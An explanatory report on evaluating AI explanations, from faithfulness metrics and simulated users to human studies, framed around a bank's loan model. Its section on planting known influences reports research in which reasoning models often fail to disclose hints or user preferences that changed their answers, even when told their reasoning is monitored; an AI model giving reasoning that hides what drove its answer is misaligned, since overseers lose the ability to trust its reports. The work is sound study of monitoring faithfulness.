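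Very detailed rules are hard to test. Dasgupta and colleagues used each decision tree as its own explanation, so the correct score was 1. Their estimate for the largest tree, which had 2,048 end points, only reached 0.9 after 4,300 cases, because many of the tree's rules had few cases to check against. They also tried an explanation that highlighted every word of a film review. This explanation fully determines the model's output, but its estimated score was 0 because no other review in the sample contained all the same words.

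### Simulation tests for written explanations

A written explanation may have no explicit conditions to check. Testers can instead use forward simulation, in which an evaluator uses the explanation to predict how the model being explained will respond to related inputs. The evaluator is often a language model rather than a person.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the evaluator might have predicted the outputs without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore test each evaluator with and without the explanation and calculate

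normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the evaluator. Hong and Roth (2026) use a similar two-stage test with people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They note that the plain difference in accuracy can be close to zero simply because the evaluator was already accurate without the explanation.

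In a February 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other language models predicted the first model's answers for real cases that differed from the original in at most two features. The normalised gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on which model wrote the explanations. By subject, it ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

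Much of this gain doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, most of the gain remained. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference was statistically clear for all five model families, but never more than 4.3 percentage points. Most of the gain seems to come from having a sensible account of how anyone might reach the answer.

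Despite the average gain, the explanation led all five evaluators to the wrong prediction in roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so anyone who had relied on that explanation would have made the wrong prediction.

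### Explanations that an AI agent has checked

A language model can also explain a different model, as a chatbot for the bank's officers might. The risk is then the one that Jacovi and Goldberg described, fluent text with no connection to the calculation it is supposed to explain. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, propose a procedure called FAX, in which the language model tests its text against the explained model before the user sees it:

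1. The language model runs explanation tools, such as SHAP and a counterfactual search, and drafts an answer to the user's question.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims and marks those with weak support.
3. It tests the marked claims by changing the input and running the explained model, up to three times per claim. If the draft attributes an action to a particular resource, for instance, removing that resource should change the action.
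4. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or qualifies those that the tests couldn't settle.

Kim and colleagues tried this on three models trained to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. One model seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to predict what each will do. For each explanation, an evaluating language model writes five predictions of what the player will do after specified changes to the game. The score is the share of predictions that come true when those changes are made. The table covers 41 scenarios, each run three times.

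| Source of the explanation | Score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| FAX | 0.46 | 38,700 |
| Same procedure without testing claims | 0.17 | 14,900 |
| Same procedure with general reflection in place of tests | 0.18 | Not reported |
| Language model using the tools as it likes | 0.18 | 6,000 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 500 (prompt only) |
| Tool outputs shown directly | 0.20 | None |

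The language model's explanations were about equally fluent with and without the tests, so a reader could not have told from the writing which were more accurate. The result for general reflection suggests that rewriting alone doesn't help. However, Kim and colleagues didn't include a comparison method that used the same number of extra model runs without aiming them at particular claims, so some of the improvement may come from the additional information.

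Kim and colleagues warn that FAX's score of 0.46 is a simulation accuracy for comparing methods under the same evaluator. It doesn't mean that 46% of the statements in a FAX explanation are true. The evaluator may draw a wrong prediction from a true statement, and it may never test some of the false ones. Each explanation also determines its own tests, so one that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. FAX's score fell to 0.28 with a smaller evaluator and to 0.40 in a second scoring run with the original one, but FAX still came first each time.

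The scoring procedure also resembles FAX, since both change the game and run the player. FAX may therefore do less well on another kind of test. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations help people.

On more familiar tasks, even a good simulation score may show little about the explanation. Kim and colleagues also explained models that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, where a random explanation would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to the explained models scored 0.74, and FAX scored 0.70. The language model could rely on general knowledge, such as that high blood sugar is a sign of diabetes, and the explained models had learned much the same thing. The bank's analyst could expect the same problem with income and debts, so there is good reason to subtract the evaluator's accuracy without an explanation from the simulation score.

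### Planting a known influence

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and readers may take this text as an explanation of the answer. One test is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Suppose the bank let a language model decide applications. The analyst could add the sentence "the branch manager expects a denial" to 200 files that the model had approved. If 40 approvals became denials and the reasoning mentioned the manager in 10 of them, the acknowledgement rate would be 25%. The analyst should also rerun the original files, since some answers may change by chance.

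In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions to test whether models would acknowledge them. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) applied the same six types of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights. Their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an officer who saw only the final answer would miss most of them.

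Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied a situation closer to office work. They planted signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, such as a set of emails. Some signs summarized the preference plainly, while others were raw material from which the model had to infer it. They checked whether the model stated a decision to adapt its answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference.

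In these tests, from August 2026, all 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. An assistant that retrieves loan files through a tool may therefore disclose less than a test with hints in the user's message would suggest.

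Gema and colleagues also report how often an answer follows the preference without the reasoning stating the decision to do so. This undisclosed share is the proportion of answers that follow the preference, multiplied by one minus the disclosure rate. If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning discloses this in 80% of those, the undisclosed share is 10%. A model with a lower disclosure rate can still have a lower undisclosed share if it follows preferences less often.

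Models are more likely to acknowledge a hint when they have to calculate the answer from it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026) compares hints that give the answer directly with hints that require calculation. Across eleven models, it concludes that the reasoning remains a usable guide when calculation is required. It uses only questions that each model can answer unaided, because a model that doesn't know the answer may have little choice but to follow the hint. This restriction roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the hints that required calculation.

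All these rates depend on who or what decides whether a text acknowledges the hint. Young cites a comparison in which three automatic classifiers judged the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Gema and colleagues found that a second judging model gave higher disclosure rates than the first for every model tested. Rates are therefore comparable only when the hints and the judge were the same.

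Planted hints may also stop working. Mayne and colleagues argue that newer models are harder to sway, which leaves fewer changed answers to examine. Success with hints may not carry over to ordinary questions either. In a study by Hase and Potts, a method for making reasoning more faithful improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints, but by only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

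A written explanation can mention every influence on a model's answer and still play no part in producing that answer. Testers check for this by cutting the reasoning short, removing a step or inserting an error, then letting the model continue and seeing whether its answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026) inserts errors and finds that models sometimes answer without relying on the reasoning they have written. It concludes that the role of the written reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. If the answer stays the same after a tester inserts a serious error, an officer shouldn't assume that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

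### Explanations that name internal components

A developer may want to know which parts of a network produce a behaviour. An explanation of this kind names a few internal components, and the tester disables all the others and measures how much of the behaviour survives:

share recovered = (score with only the named components − score with everything disabled) / (full score − score with everything disabled).

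Suppose three components add 6, 3 and 1 points to a network's score for an answer, and the explanation names only the first. If the tester disables the other two by setting their outputs to zero, the network keeps 6 of the 10 points, or 60%.

The tester could instead replace each disabled component's output with its average over many inputs. If the three averages are 2, 3 and 0.5 points, the score is 5.5 with everything disabled and 9.5 with the first component restored. The explanation now recovers 4 of the 4.5 points lost by disabling everything, or 89%. The second component accounts for most of the difference, because it adds 3 points on every input. It helps to produce the score but doesn't distinguish this input from others. Before choosing how to disable components, the developer has to decide whether the test should measure what produces the score or what distinguishes this input,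 as with baseline values.

The share can also exceed 100% if the disabled components were working against the answer. It equals 100% when the explanation names every component, so a report should always give how many components were named.

Other tools describe a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, without disabling anything. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested three of these tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. An evaluating model, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to judge whether edits like this would change the behaviour.

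None of the three tools improved the evaluator's predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. Their outputs usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. One tool's outputs stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted quirks, so success on those tests may not carry over to natural behaviour. The result applies less to explanations that testers check by disabling components, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene in the network.

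### Comparing different forms

A rule's 95% precision can't be compared with a written explanation's 30% gain, because the percentages measure different things. Even a measure that applies to several forms of explanation can mislead. Dasgupta and colleagues' consistency score, for example, requires cases with the same explanation, so they simplified SHAP's output to create matches. On the census data, the estimated consistency was 0.02 for the unsimplified values, 0.15 for the order of the features and 0.68 for their signs. An analyst could therefore make SHAP look better or worse than a rule by choosing how to simplify its output.

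Different forms of explanation are easier to compare when the same evaluator uses each one to predict the model's decisions. The analyst could test every form on the same 200 altered loan files, with a mix of approvals and denials, so that no explanation determines its own tests. Suppose the evaluator predicts 70% of the decisions correctly without an explanation. A rule raises this to 95% for the 40 files it covers but doesn't help with the other 160, so overall accuracy is 75% and the normalised gain is 17%. A written explanation that raises accuracy to 78% across all the files has a gain of 27%, even though it is less reliable than the rule where the rule applies.

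The choice of evaluator affects this comparison. A language model may be able to use explanations that are too long for an officer, so the analyst should repeat at least part of the test with officers.

Analysts can also compare how much computing different explanations need, if they count everything required to produce them. For a counterfactual or a rule, this depends mainly on how many times the method runs the model. Each run takes almost no computing for a scoring rule but may take a lot for a large network. FAX used about 2.6 times as many tokens as the same procedure without tests. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1–2 on each full investigation of a behaviour, so investigating 400 denials at that price would cost $400–800.

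The most direct way to compare explanations is still to measure their effect on the task, such as how many mistaken denials officers catch. This may rank them differently than a test of how well people predict the model's decisions. A counterfactual about income alone may do little to help an evaluator predict the model's other decisions, but it could be the most useful explanation for an officer reviewing a file with an outdated income figure.

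## Do technical scores predict how well people do the task?

When researchers have given people explanations and compared their results with the technical scores, the match has mostly been weak. A score that goes with better human performance in one experiment may go with worse performance in another. If the method with the best scores were also the one that helped loan officers most, the bank's analyst would save a lot of work, because software can score thousands of explanations overnight, while a trial with officers can take weeks.

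### What studies with people measure

| Measure | How a study records it |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Participants rate statements such as "the explanations are useful" |
| Trust | Participants rate how willing they are to depend on the AI |
| Ability to predict the model | Share of the model's outputs that participants predict correctly |
| Decision accuracy | Share of cases that participants decide correctly |
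| Over-reliance | Share of the AI's wrong outputs that participants follow |
| Under-reliance | Share of the AI's right outputs that participants reject |
| Complementary performance | Whether person and AI together decide more accurately than either alone |

Suppose the bank tests its officers on 100 past applications for which it knows the right decision. The officers get 70 right by themselves, and the model gets 80 right. When the officers see the model's decisions, they follow 72 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so their under-reliance is 10% and their over-reliance is 60%. They now get 80 right, 72 by following the model and 8 by overriding it, which is no better than the model alone. If an explanation cut over-reliance to 40% and left under-reliance unchanged, the officers would get 84 right, more than they or the model would get alone.

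Accuracy alone can hide a change in behaviour. An explanation that made officers more suspicious of every decision might lead them to follow 68 of the model's right decisions and 8 of its wrong ones. They would still get 80 cases right, but they would overrule more of the model's decisions, both right and wrong. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which uses a loan prediction task, therefore records accuracy, reliance, under-reliance and mental effort separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. Asking officers for a decision before showing them the model's output also helps, because an officer who already agreed with the model wasn't relying on it.

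Higher trust isn't a benefit in itself. Officers who trusted the model completely would follow all its decisions, including the 20 wrong ones.

### Separating the explanation from the AI's advice

A study needs a control group that sees the AI's output without an explanation. In the example, the officers went from 70 right to 80 just by seeing the model's decisions. If the bank compared officers working alone with officers who saw both the decisions and the explanations, it might attribute those 10 points to the explanations.

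iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a trial where this control changed the conclusion. Evaluators screened real submissions to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve. The AI's recommendations improved their decisions when they came without reasons. Adding a written explanation made evaluators follow the AI more often, but they challenged it less when it was wrong, and their decisions didn't improve.

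*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) is a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. People performed better with AI support that included explanations, but the explanations weren't the decisive reason. The measured effect of the explanations also varied with the studies' risk of bias, so differences in study quality may explain some of the conflicting results in this field.

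An average over many experiments can hide benefits in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of an explanation as the difference in accuracy between people who have it and people who don't. In its reanalysis of an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The paper also estimates that if explanations helped people make full use of the information in the text, accuracy could rise by roughly 10% in that task and 15% in judging the sentiment of reviews, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction.

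Few experiments let people learn from their mistakes, but officers eventually find out which loans went bad. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), another meta-analysis, includes ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task, but only four of them included AI explanations. A short trial without feedback may therefore underestimate the benefit of an explanation that officers would learn to use over several months.

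The bank could also test an alternative to explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and rely on AI too little, and it proposes combining judgements that people and the AI make independently. If this caught more mistaken denials than showing officers an explanation, the bank might not need the explanation for this purpose.

### Three saliency maps, three different verdicts

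In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared people's opinions, people's abilities and technical scores for the same set of explanations. They showed each participant, a graduate in information and communication technology, saliency maps from either Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, whose maps look like outlines of the object. They predicted in their preregistration that Guided Backpropagation would do best with users.

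Each participant completed 12 trials. In each, they looked at three photographs of the same kind of object, such as an ostrich, each with a map. They then estimated what percentage of such photographs the classifier gets right, and judged which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. After the last trial, they rated their satisfaction and trust from 1 to 5. The sample was 168 people after exclusions, and the main analyses cover 166.

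| Measure | Better | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | Lower | **18.1** | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | Lower | **37%** | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction | Higher | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | Higher | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Insertion | Higher | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
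| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | Lower | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy (how widely the map spreads importance) | Lower | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Localisation (share of importance inside boxes that people drew around the object) | Higher | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy best, with a mean error of 18.1 points. Guided Backpropagation users did 2.2 points worse and LIME users 3.2 points worse, both statistically significant differences. For single photographs, only Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME was significant. Satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire wouldn't have identified the most helpful method. The technical metrics wouldn't have identified it either, since Guided Backpropagation scored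 best on four of the seven.

None of the groups did well. Their error rates for single photographs were 37–40%, and random guessing would give 50%. The experiment had no group without maps, so it shows how the maps compare with each other but not whether any of them helped.

Kares and colleagues then tested whether participants made better estimates for the kinds of object whose maps had better technical scores. Of the 21 tests (seven metrics for each of three methods), 12 were significant, and in seven of those, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, participants in the Grad-CAM and LIME groups made larger errors when the maps were more stable. Deletion and localisation were the only metrics for which every significant result linked better scores to better estimates.

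This part of the study is weaker than the comparison of the groups. There were only 12 kinds of object, so each metric has 12 values per method, however many people looked at the maps. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between kinds of object. If the classifier's accuracy happened to be hard to guess for two or three kinds, the result could be statistically significant in either direction.

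Two of the seven surprising results may also come from interpreting the sparseness metric in the wrong direction. Kares and colleagues treat lower sparseness as better because they take it to mean a more concise map. But entropy, their other measure of conciseness, ranks the three methods in the opposite order. If higher sparseness actually means a more concise map, both results are in the expected direction, and Guided Backpropagation scored best on five metrics instead of four.

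The way the maps were presented may have favoured Grad-CAM. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and Guided Backpropagation had no background image. Kares and colleagues placed the original photograph above every map to reduce the difference. They also suggest that the effect was small because satisfaction and trust were similar in all three groups, but this is weak evidence, since neither measure reflected the differences in ability.

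The participants were also more technical than most users, though about half had no experience with saliency maps. Kares and colleagues expect that lay people might do worse. But a radiologist would know far more about the images than these participants could.

Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. There is reason to be even more cautious, because the method failed the original weight-scrambling test and passed only a later version with different images. Also, two of the four measures on which it scored best were conciseness and localisation, which don't measure faithfulness. A map that mostly traces the outline of an ostrich could score well on both but reveal little about when the classifier goes wrong.

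### Learning to predict a model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier and larger experiment on whether explanations teach people how a model behaves. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps, and repeated this cycle twice more with new examples. Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test because a map might give away the answer. If maps were red for one class and blue for the other, participants could predict every output correctly without learning how the model works.

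One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the model. The second control tests whether a colourful picture helps merely by making people pay more attention.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online, and about 240 passed the checks for each of three tasks. In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. The second task was classifying leaves, which is hard for non-experts. In the third, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives participants' accuracy relative to the group without maps, combined over the three cycles, so 1 means no benefit. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

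| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps that ignore the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Explanations sometimes helped people a lot. After the first five husky and wolf images, people with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's outputs, compared with 55.7% for people without maps. The best method depended on the task. Plain gradients helped little with huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves, and no method helped with foxes.

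A lack of faithfulness doesn't seem to explain the failure on foxes. Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. The comparison used one faithfulness metric and six methods per task, so it can't establish that faithfulness harms users, but it gives the analyst no reason to choose a method by its deletion score.

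Colin and colleagues think the maps failed because they show which regions of an image influenced the model but not which features of those regions mattered. A map can highlight a fox's ear, but the viewer doesn't know whether the ear's shape, size or colour mattered. Visual similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes was strongly correlated with less useful maps. Map complexity explained less. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. The explanation based on similarity is plausible, but it needs testing on more than these three tasks.

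Deletion seems to be a better predictor in Kares and colleagues' study, where better deletion scores were associated with better estimates in two of the groups. That result comes from comparing different images explained by the *same* method. When the study compared methods, Guided Backpropagation scored best on deletion, but people did best with Grad-CAM. A metric may therefore help to identify the cases in which one method's explanations work well, yet be a poor guide for choosing between methods.

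### What people like and what helps them

Technical scores for counterfactual explanations don't reliably match people's opinions either. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals for perceived accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. About 24 people rated each counterfactual, and the researchers combined the five ratings into an overall quality score.

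Across all 85, only one of the seven metrics, the "trust score", correlated significantly with overall quality, at 0.31. This score measures how much closer the changed input is to training cases of its new class than to those of any other class, and has nothing to do with human trust. The other six correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics, including the size of the change and the number of changed features, correlated negatively with some ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, a different set of metrics correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes in the mushroom task and more comprehensive ones in the obesity task.

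The directions of those correlations are uncertain because participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), where lower is better, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If it wasn't reversed, people preferred larger changes to the mushrooms, and the only metric that was significant overall was associated with worse ratings. Either way, no single metric predicted ratings across all three datasets.

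Combining metrics didn't predict people's ratings well either. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five types of predictive model. On average, even the best type did worse than guessing the mean rating every time. One combination of three metrics explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction, but this was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations, so much of it may be luck. With only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so it may have missed moderate relationships.

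These were also opinions, and people can do better with an explanation without liking it more. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge whether a model had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that they weren't expected to know. Participants saw each digit beside three examples of the class the model had chosen. One group saw the examples closest to the digit according to the model. The other group saw examples, chosen by a new method, that were typical of the class in the regions that mattered most for recognising it. If the model had made a mistake, the digit should then look different from the examples.

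| Result | Closest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's wrong answers (5 = correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of the model's right answers (5 = correct) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements about the model | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgements about the model | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

People shown typical examples were better at spotting errors and no more suspicious of right answers. The two groups didn't differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or how helpful they found the examples. Ford and Keane suggest this may be an advantage, since people became more accurate without placing more trust in a system they didn't fully understand.

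A technical metric could have led the analyst to choose the worse method. The typical examples were farther from the digit than the closest examples were (average distance 6.87 versus 4.92), so a proximity score would have ranked the typical ones lower. A score for closeness to the typical digit would have ranked them higher, but the method selects examples for almost exactly that property. The experiment supports typical examples over close ones, though it used only clean, centred digits. It had no group without examples, so it doesn't show how much either kind adds to the model's answer alone.

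### Is plausibility a useful criterion?

Many researchers score explanations by plausibility, which is how closely they match what people would highlight. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites a review in which 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, more than any other criterion.

Judging explanations by how well they match human reasoning is popular for good reasons. People follow an explanation more easily when it points to things they already consider relevant. They also judge one another's explanations by whether they make sense, and a sensible reason often accompanies a right answer. A model that relies on the same evidence as experts may have learned the subject better. Kares and colleagues' localisation result gives this view some support, because maps that stayed within human-drawn boxes were associated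 with better estimates in two groups. However, they note that earlier studies found no such link.

Jin and colleagues reply that an explanation can be clear without being plausible. In their example, a model recognises a bee by the flowers around it. A heat map over the flowers may puzzle a viewer, but adding the word "flowers" makes the model's mistake obvious. They also argue that training a model to produce more plausible explanations may improve the model but doesn't make the explanation method better at revealing what the model does.

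Their main objection is that a plausible explanation can persuade someone to accept a wrong prediction, and the usual methods do nothing to make explanations less plausible when the model is wrong. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations for right and wrong predictions.

They use a short proof to show how this affects decisions. Suppose again that the bank's model is right 80% of the time and the officers 70%. If the officers accept 60% of the model's right decisions and 60% of its wrong ones, and decide the rest themselves, their accuracy is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76%. This is a weighted average of 80 and 70, so no acceptance rate can raise it above 80. To beat the model, the officers have to accept right decisions more often than wrong ones. If they accepted 90% of the right ones and 30% of the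 wrong ones, their accuracy would be about 87%.

The proof assumes that officers accept or reject a decision based only on how plausible its explanation looks, and that they ignore the model when they decide for themselves. Real officers can also reject a decision because something in the file looks wrong. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may combine their own judgement with the AI's in less clear-cut ways.

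To test whether plausibility persuades people, Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours from 25 scans. The surgeons gave a first opinion, saw the AI's prediction with a heat map, and then made a final decision. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.5 when the final decision agreed with the AI and 3.8 when it didn't. The difference remained after adjustment for how easy each scan was. But a surgeon who already agreed with the AI may have found its map more convincing for that reason, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

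Jin and colleagues also compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans. Methods whose maps were more plausible on average produced more misleading explanations, meaning plausible maps for wrong predictions. Some of this is almost unavoidable, since a method whose maps are generally plausible will tend to produce plausible maps for wrong predictions too. Jin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the methods also differed in faithfulness.

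Both sides can agree on a narrower use of plausibility. Jin and colleagues would keep it as a step towards measuring usefulness, by checking how closely it correlates with whether the AI is right. The bank's analyst could ask officers to rate how plausible the explanations are for 100 correct and 100 mistaken denials, without telling them which is which. If the mistaken denials get clearly lower ratings, an implausible explanation is a useful warning. If the ratings are the same, more plausible explanations would only make officers accept more of the AI's decisions, right or wrong.

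### Simulated users

The simulation evaluations mentioned earlier use software in place of the officers. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) calls these tests SimEvals. A machine-learning model, called the agent, receives the information a user would see and learns to answer the user's question. For the bank, the agent could train on several thousand loan files with their explanations, each labelled by whether the denial rests on an outdated income figure. The analyst would then test the agent on new files. If it did no better with the explanations than without them, the explanations probably lack the information officers need.

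The paper compares agents with people on three use cases: predicting a model's output, reasoning about changed inputs, and finding faults in data. The results for people came from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal and new studies with online workers. Agents did better with the explanations that people could use than with those that people couldn't. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, adds that where people did significantly better with one explanation than another, the agents' performance also differed between the two.

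*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the approach to fraud detection and compared the results with an experiment on real users by Amarasinghe and colleagues. Neither the agents nor the people did better with any of the explanation methods than without explanations. This agreement is encouraging but limited evidence, because both tests may have been too insensitive to detect a benefit. It would be more convincing if the agents did better with one particular method and fraud analysts then did too.

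An agent's success shows that the information is present, but a person may not be able to extract it. Unlike a person, the agent can compare sixty attributions without tiring and has no bias towards explanations that confirm prior beliefs. The survey therefore concludes that simulation can't yet replace people. An agent's failure is usually more informative, but an explanation that fails the agent may still help an officer who knows something about local employers. SimEvals are best for narrowing ten candidate methods to two or three before a trial.

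### Why faithfulness still matters

Faithfulness can affect usefulness even when the two are only weakly correlated. Suppose an explanation helps an officer only to the extent that its statements are both true and understood. For four imaginary methods, the table multiplies the share of statements that are true by the share that are understood.

| Method | Statements that are true | Statements that officers understand | True and understood |
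|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| B | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| D | 60% | 90% | 54% |

The most faithful method helps least, so the correlation is negative. But making any of the four methods more faithful would help officers more, if it stayed as easy to understand. Experiments that compare existing methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods also differ in format, detail and appearance. The metrics are also imperfect, so a low correlation with deletion scores may partly mean that deletion measures faithfulness poorly for those images.

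A trial with people can also miss a false explanation that matters later. Suppose the bank's model wrongly penalises a recent change of address, and this affects one denial in 100. A trial with 50 randomly chosen denials has about a 60% chance of containing no such case. An explanation method that always left out the change of address could do very well in that trial. A faithfulness test on several thousand files would be much more likely to expose the omission, and it wouldn't take any of the officers' time.

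The benefit of a false explanation may also be temporary. Officers could use Jacovi and Goldberg's misleading heat map to catch mistakes only while its appearance tracked the model's accuracy, and that relationship might change when the bank retrained the model.

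## How are technical and human results combined into a choice?

By now the bank's analyst may have faithfulness scores from several thousand loan files, stability scores from repeated runs, and results from a trial with officers. A different explanation method could do best on each. The analyst therefore needs an order for running the tests and a rule for choosing one method from the results.

### The order of assessment

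Technical tests come first mainly because they are cheaper than studies with people. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging written at the US Food and Drug Administration. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, also want an explanation to be mathematically sound before anyone studies how users respond to it.

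The table applies this order to the loan officers' task and lists the results that should send the analyst back.

| Step | What the analyst does | Results that send the analyst back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the requirements | Writes down the properties, the minimum scores and the rule for combining results | No method could meet two of the requirements at once: narrow the use case |
| 2. Apply minimum technical tests | Rejects methods that do no better than random explanations, ignore the model or change their top entries on a rerun | Every method fails: look for other methods or a simpler model. Random explanations pass: replace the metric |
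| 3. Compare the survivors | Scores them on the metric that matches what the explanation claims | The ranking reverses with the baseline value: return to step 1 and decide which comparison the officers need |
| 4. Try simulated users | Trains software to spot outdated incomes, with and without each explanation | No explanation helps the software: return to step 2 with methods that supply different information |
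| 5. Run a human study | Compares officers who see only the model's decision with officers who also see an explanation | Officers fail where the software succeeded: redesign the display. Officers accept more of the model's mistakes: repeat the faithfulness tests on those files |
| 6. Monitor after deployment | Tracks how many mistakes officers catch, and how long they take | The bank retrains the model: return to step 2. Officers catch fewer mistakes: return to step 5 |

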